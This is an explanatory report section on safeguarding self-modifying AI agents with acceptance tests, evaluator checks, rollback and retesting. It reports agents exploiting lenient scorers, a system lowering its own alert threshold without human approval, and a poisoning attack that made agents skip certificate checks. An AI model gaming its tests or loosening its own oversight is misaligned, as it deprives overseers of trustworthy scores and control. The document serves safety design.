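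There is also a theoretical argument that some limits protect learning. Suppose an agent accepts any change to itself that raises its score on the tasks it has seen. It could build a table of correct answers to those tasks, since each added answer would raise the score. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the full table would score 100%, but it might do no better than guessing on new questions, so the score would no longer predict how well the agent does on future work.

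Statistical learning theory gives an exact condition for yes-or-no predictions. Let R be the set of all decision rules the agent could reach through permitted changes. The VC dimension of R, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of cases on which the rules in R can produce all 2ᵈ patterns of answers. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite.

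The condition is that d must be finite. If it is, then for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, a certain number of independent examples is enough for the agent to come within ε of the best rule in R with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from. The number required grows in proportion to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

If the VC dimension d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. d must be finite for all the versions the agent could become taken together, not just for each one. A version with a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can choose among infinitely many such versions may have an infinite VC dimension.

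Current agents satisfy the condition, but only trivially. Their models are frozen and their code has to fit on a disk, so they can reach only a finite number of programs. If an agent's repository can hold at most one megabyte, or 8 million bits, d is at most about 8 million.

A guarantee for a set that large has no practical value. For pass-or-fail tasks, a standard bound gives the number of tasks needed for the measured success rate of every reachable program to lie within 10 percentage points of its true rate, with 95% confidence. For the one-megabyte repository, that number is about 277 million. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its candidates on at most 200 tasks.

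The problem remains at a realistic scale, although the bound covers the worst case and real agents try only a few of the programs they could write. With 80 candidates written in advance and 60 test tasks, the same bound allows an error of 26 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, the error falls to about 6 points. Candidates that an agent designs after seeing earlier scores can fit the test tasks more closely, so they need an even stricter test.

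The theory also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. The repository agent can't rely on this, because the libraries it updates keep changing. The theorem therefore supports limiting what an agent can become, but it doesn't show where to set the limit for an agent like this. The calculation for 80 candidates is more useful in practice, since a builder can reduce the error by allowing fewer candidates or testing each one on more tasks.

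## Letting an agent change itself through an acceptance test

A builder can allow self-modification by letting the agent propose changes that take effect only if they pass an acceptance test run by the control layer. The agent edits a copy of its own files. The control layer runs the current version and the copy on the same tasks, then installs or discards the copy based on the results. The agent can still learn from experience, but only through changes that pass the test.

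### The Infinity Machine's rule

The Infinity Machine applies such a test to its genome, the part of the system that its agents may change. The meta agent proposes one edit at a time and states the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the failures the edit should fix. According to Ganesan, the kernel then applies four rules:

1. The edit may change at most 12 files, all in the genome.
2. The kernel scores the current version and the edited one on two sets of tasks. The edited version's score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either set.
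3. Running the edited version may cost at most 1.5 times as much as running the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since so large a jump could mean that the edit exploits the scorer.

The first set contains three small programming problems, such as planning a route, and the second contains two. *Self-Harness* similarly uses its withheld tasks to reveal damage that the proposing model lacked the information to avoid.

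The table applies the rules to two edits. The first is hypothetical. The second is a playbook of four lessons that the system wrote after reviewing 16 of its own runs, and it is the only edit the system has put through the test. One lesson was to try a restricted search for about a minute before committing to a long one.

| Check | Invented edit to a tool | The system's own playbook |
|---|---|---|
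| Score on the first set | 0.927 → 0.950 | 0.927 → 0.944 |
| Score on the second set | 1.000 → 0.980 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Cost of running the tasks | $2.72 → $2.45 (0.90 times) | $2.72 → $5.50 (2.02 times) |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

The invented edit passes even though it lowers the score on the second set, because a loss of 0.02 is within the allowance. The playbook lowered neither score but failed on cost because it made the agent run more experiments. Its gain of 0.017 could be due to chance, since each task was run only once. Ganesan leaves a person to decide whether such a gain would be worth twice the cost.

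The acceptance test has not yet accepted an edit, so every discovery that Ganesan reports on the research problems came from the original genome. The Infinity Machine therefore shows that an acceptance test can stop a change, but not that it lets useful learning through.

The human-review rule could not have applied here. If scores run from 0 to 1, an edit can add at most 0.073 to a score of 0.927, far less than the 0.3 that triggers a review. On that scale, the rule can catch a suspicious jump only when the current version scores 0.7 or lower.

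Scores can also be misleading, as in the four cases mentioned earlier where agents working on research problems exploited lenient scorers. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but in 8 of these at least part of the gain came from a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy additional check.

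### Small losses that add up

The Infinity Machine compares each edit with the current version, so small losses can accumulate. Five edits like the one in the invented example would each pass, but together they would lower the score on the second set by 0.10. Costs can grow faster, since four edits that each multiply the cost by 1.5 make the agent about five times as expensive to run.

*HarnessX* (2026) reports a real case under a stricter rule. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and the rule rejects any edit that makes it fail a task it had previously solved. On one benchmark, five successive edits of the same type passed, but performance fell by 14% after the sixth. No single edit had broken the rule, but the earlier ones had done damage too small for the test to detect.

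Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as the current one would expose this kind of decline. A builder can also require a minimum gain. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that if every accepted change improves the expected score by at least γ, then n accepted changes improve it by at least nγ. It also gives an upper limit on the chance that the test accepts a smaller improvement by mistake, provided that the mix of tasks stays the same.

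Demonstrating a small gain takes many tasks. Suppose both versions attempt the same n tasks, with scores between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by more than t with probability at most δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / t².

For t = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, n is about 6,700. The bound covers the worst case, so a builder could often manage with fewer, but The Infinity Machine uses five tasks, which is too few to reliably detect a change of 0.03. If the agent proposes 20 candidates and the builder wants to limit the chance of error across all of them to 5%, each candidate needs about 13,300 fresh tasks.

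More tasks don't help if the evaluator is biased, and some candidates may be better than others at producing work that the evaluator overrates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore proposes having both the everyday evaluator and a more trusted reference procedure score a separate sample for each candidate. The acceptance test then allows for the difference between their scores. Lonkar tested this only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

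A test can also check less than its builder intended. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, an agent proposed 2,306 rules for itself over 16 runs, and the test rejected 1,062 of them, or 46%. But on one benchmark, the harness set its replay limit in agent turns while the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question. On Terminal-Bench, the system did no replay-based regression testing. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many harmful rules passed these weaker checks.

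### Why no automatic test can be perfect

An acceptance test is sound if it accepts only changes that are improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if programs may run for any length of time, no automatic test that always reaches a decision is both sound and complete, so better engineering can't produce one.

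The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that a sound and complete test exists:

1. Let the current program output 0, so that its true score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains a copy of the test and runs it on the candidate's own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computing theory, guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.
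3. If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. If the test rejects it, the candidate outputs 1.
4. If the test accepts, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the test isn't sound.
5. If the test rejects, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the test isn't complete.

The assumption leads to a contradiction either way. Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the test only has to find one improvement among the agent's proposals instead of judging them all. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the builder tolerates a wrong decision up to a third of the time. Hiding the test from the agent makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

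A builder can get soundness alone by having the test reject every change, or completeness alone by having it accept every change. A more useful test requires a proof that each change helps, as in the Gödel machine. It never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many genuine ones.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it gives little indication of how often a real test fails. A repository agent improving its prompts is unlikely to write the candidate in step 2 by accident. The practical danger is an agent that learns to predict the test's decisions and aims for its weak points. The theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure, but people can also decide wrongly. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of deciding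 what programs do.

### What time limits restore

A guarantee returns if the builder limits how long each program may run, how many proposals the test considers, and how long the agent may take to generate each one. The test can then try everything:

1. It runs the current program up to the time limit and records its score.
2. It generates the first proposal and skips it if this takes too long.
3. It runs the proposed program up to the same time limit.
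4. It accepts the program if it scores higher than the current one. Otherwise it moves to the next proposal, until it reaches the maximum number.

This procedure always finishes. It never accepts a program that fails to beat the current one within the time limit, and it finds an improvement if the permitted proposals contain one. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself, which takes longer than its own time limit, so it scores 0.

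The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score, which also counts slow answers, falls. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
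| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the repository agent's acceptance test stops every task after ten minutes, the agent may gradually lose its ability to make slow, difficult repairs, even if nobody attacks the test. Each update makes the agent fast at one task but leads it to give up on another. The loss matters only if a maintainer would have waited for those repairs. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer limit, which would reveal the missing repairs. They leave open how fast such losses could grow if the agent adapts to the testing schedule.

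For agents that interact with an environment, the guarantee also requires a finite set of possible actions and observations, with probabilities that the test can calculate. The repository agent doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can calculate the probabilities of what the next release of a library will contain.

### Approvals that go out of date

A version can pass a good test and later become unsafe, even if nobody edits it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied how this happens. They are not the group behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.

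The experiments used small programs that must check permissions before they act, for example before opening a session or writing a file. AI models repeatedly edited these programs to make them use fewer resources without changing which actions they allowed. The environment recorded each action independently of the program's own report, so the experiments measured both unauthorized effects and whether permitted work was completed.

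One edit shows the problem:

1. The original program asks a permission service before every action.
2. An edited version saves the answer and asks again only when the permission's version number changes. It costs less and passes every test.
3. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which depend on someone else's permission. Revoking that other permission cancels the delegated one but doesn't change its version number.
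4. The edited program continues to act on its saved answer. The original program still asks every time, so it stops.

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories of such edits, six for each combination of two search systems, two editing models and two kinds of new dependency. The new dependency and tests for it appeared after the eighth edit. Each search system kept an archive of earlier programs and their scores.

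Choosing programs by their old scores left an unsafe program in place in 22 of the 48 histories, even after 100 edits. Each of those 22 archives contained a correct alternative, but the unsafe program ranked higher because of its outdated score. In all 22 cases the editing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheaper programs had passed every test before the change. When Zhang and colleagues retested the same archives under the new rules, they found a fully correct program to run in all 48.

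Retesting worked less well on separately written tests that combined events in ways the current test didn't include. Of the 48 programs chosen after retesting, 6 were unsafe on these tests, compared with 24 when the old scores were used to choose.

A related experiment with 72 histories shows that programs have to be retested before they are run. Retesting them only before editing left 22 unsafe programs in use, while retesting them before running left none that were unsafe on the original set of tests. The frozen original program also stayed correct in all 72 histories after the change.

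That result supports keeping an unmodified version as a fallback, but it doesn't justify restoring just any approved version. In the same 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues looked at the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. A rollback therefore needs a fresh test of the version it restores. Comparing bytes would not reveal the problem, because the program has not changed since it was approved.

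### When every proposal fails

Rejecting a bad proposal doesn't help if the version already running is also bad. Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 cases, the tests rejected both proposed repairs and the current program. In all 14, a rule that keeps the current version when nothing passes left the unsafe program running, while restoring the original program was safe.

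The control layer therefore needs a separate rule for what to run after a rejection. It can restore an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pause the agent if none does. In another experiment, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the original. Pausing the agent prevented unauthorized actions while the model worked on a repair, but it also stopped all permitted work. The repair took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two rounds in the other.

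Starting the repair from an older version can also help. When the models that had produced the 42 unsafe programs repaired them, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the current code, compared with only one when the models edited the original code. The difference nearly disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired almost all the programs from either starting point.

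These safeguards still allowed useful improvement. In the largest experiment, 288 sets of matched runs started from correct programs and continued for 12 rounds:

| Safeguard | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial tests for three rounds, then full tests | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| A guard that blocks unauthorized actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Rollback to a version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
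| Full tests from the first round | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The first row shows the largest saving, partly because some programs skipped necessary checks. The guard prevented unauthorized actions, but some of the programs it guarded failed to do work they were allowed to do. Rollback and full testing kept every program correct while saving over 43% of the original running cost.

Those savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them when each accepted version handled only one batch of work. An agent that changes itself often and uses each version briefly may therefore gain nothing. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was still 35% lower than the original's with rollback and 37% lower with full testing.

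The experiments also assume that somebody updates the tests as soon as the rules change. For the repository agent, a maintainer would first have to notice that a new library release had changed how permissions work.

### Who may change the test

A test that never changes will eventually miss new dangers, so someone must be able to revise it. If the agent can revise the test alone, it can make its own changes pass. Eisenach and colleagues would prevent this for L3M by putting the evaluation criteria under a separate grant.

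*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) adds the rule that builders write the test for each new ability before they build the ability, and rerun all earlier tests after every change. The system therefore never chooses the standard its own changes must meet.

The system described there can also propose changes to its own safety policy. Software compares the old and new rules to determine whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. Stricter changes can take effect automatically once they pass the tests, but looser ones always need a person's approval. A proposal must also predict its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes it if the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval.

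This arrangement makes unauthorized effects less likely, but it can reduce useful work. If the agent can tighten its rules alone but needs a person to loosen them, an attacker who supplies misleading evidence might make it refuse more and more legitimate requests. Tightening and loosening are also harder to tell apart for tests than for thresholds. Adding a test looks like tightening, but a mistaken test could force the repository agent to preserve a bug. It may also be right to delete a test, despite the apparent loosening, after a library has deliberately changed its behaviour.

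The builders also test their checker by giving it deliberately broken models of the system, such as one in which an action bypasses the permission check, and it has to find the fault. This is a useful precaution against a test that accepts everything, but *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* acknowledges that all its results come from its own tests.

People can also bias a test, for instance by dropping tasks whose scores they don't like. In a release process that *ExecCritic* proposes but doesn't evaluate, a release owner fixes the tasks, thresholds, cost budget and treatment of crashes before running either version, so nobody can later remove or relabel a task to change the decision.

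### Evaluators that change with the agent

Some researchers want the evaluator to improve along with the agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) gives good reasons. Some tasks, such as writing research papers, have no direct benchmark. On others, the score stops guiding improvement once agents reach the maximum or learn to exploit the benchmark.

Its system keeps one evaluator fixed for a period, so that all agents in that period face the same standard, and may then replace the evaluator. In one experiment, writing agents that developed alongside their evaluators raised their acceptance rate with a panel of reviewers from 21.8% to 40.5%, though acceptance by a panel is only a proxy for a paper's quality.

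The new evaluator also has to pass a test. *VeriEvolve* (2026) points out that the Red Queen system checks new evaluators against held-out cases with known answers, and that related systems rely on a formal proof checker, an external benchmark or human judgement. VeriEvolve builds evaluators without using a benchmark's own checking program, but uses that program to decide which evaluators to admit. These systems still use a fixed standard, but to judge evaluators instead of agents.

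*Verify by Doing* (2026) allows more freedom. In a single round, an editing model may change any combination of the prompts, scoring criteria and skills of both the agent and its evaluator. A higher score after such a round could mean that the agent improved or that the evaluator now gives higher scores for the same work.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how to separate the two effects. The builder saves earlier versions and scores them with both evaluators under the same conditions. Suppose the results are:

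| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| New agent | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The reported score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, but the agent improved by only 0.02 or 0.03. The rest of the increase comes from the new evaluator. The builder can't tell from this comparison which evaluator is right, so they still need a trusted reference.

Checking an evaluator on known cases can also miss a basic mistake. In the Infinity Machine run where worse solutions scored higher, the checks confirmed that the agent-written verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but didn't test whether a better solution scored higher than a worse one. Ganesan plans to add that check, which needs only two valid solutions of known quality.

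Correcting the evaluator doesn't undo the changes it has already accepted. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack of the kind mentioned earlier on Hyperagents. Later versions inherited the instruction to skip certificate checks and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A builder who corrects a faulty test therefore has to retest the versions that test accepted, including those in the archive.
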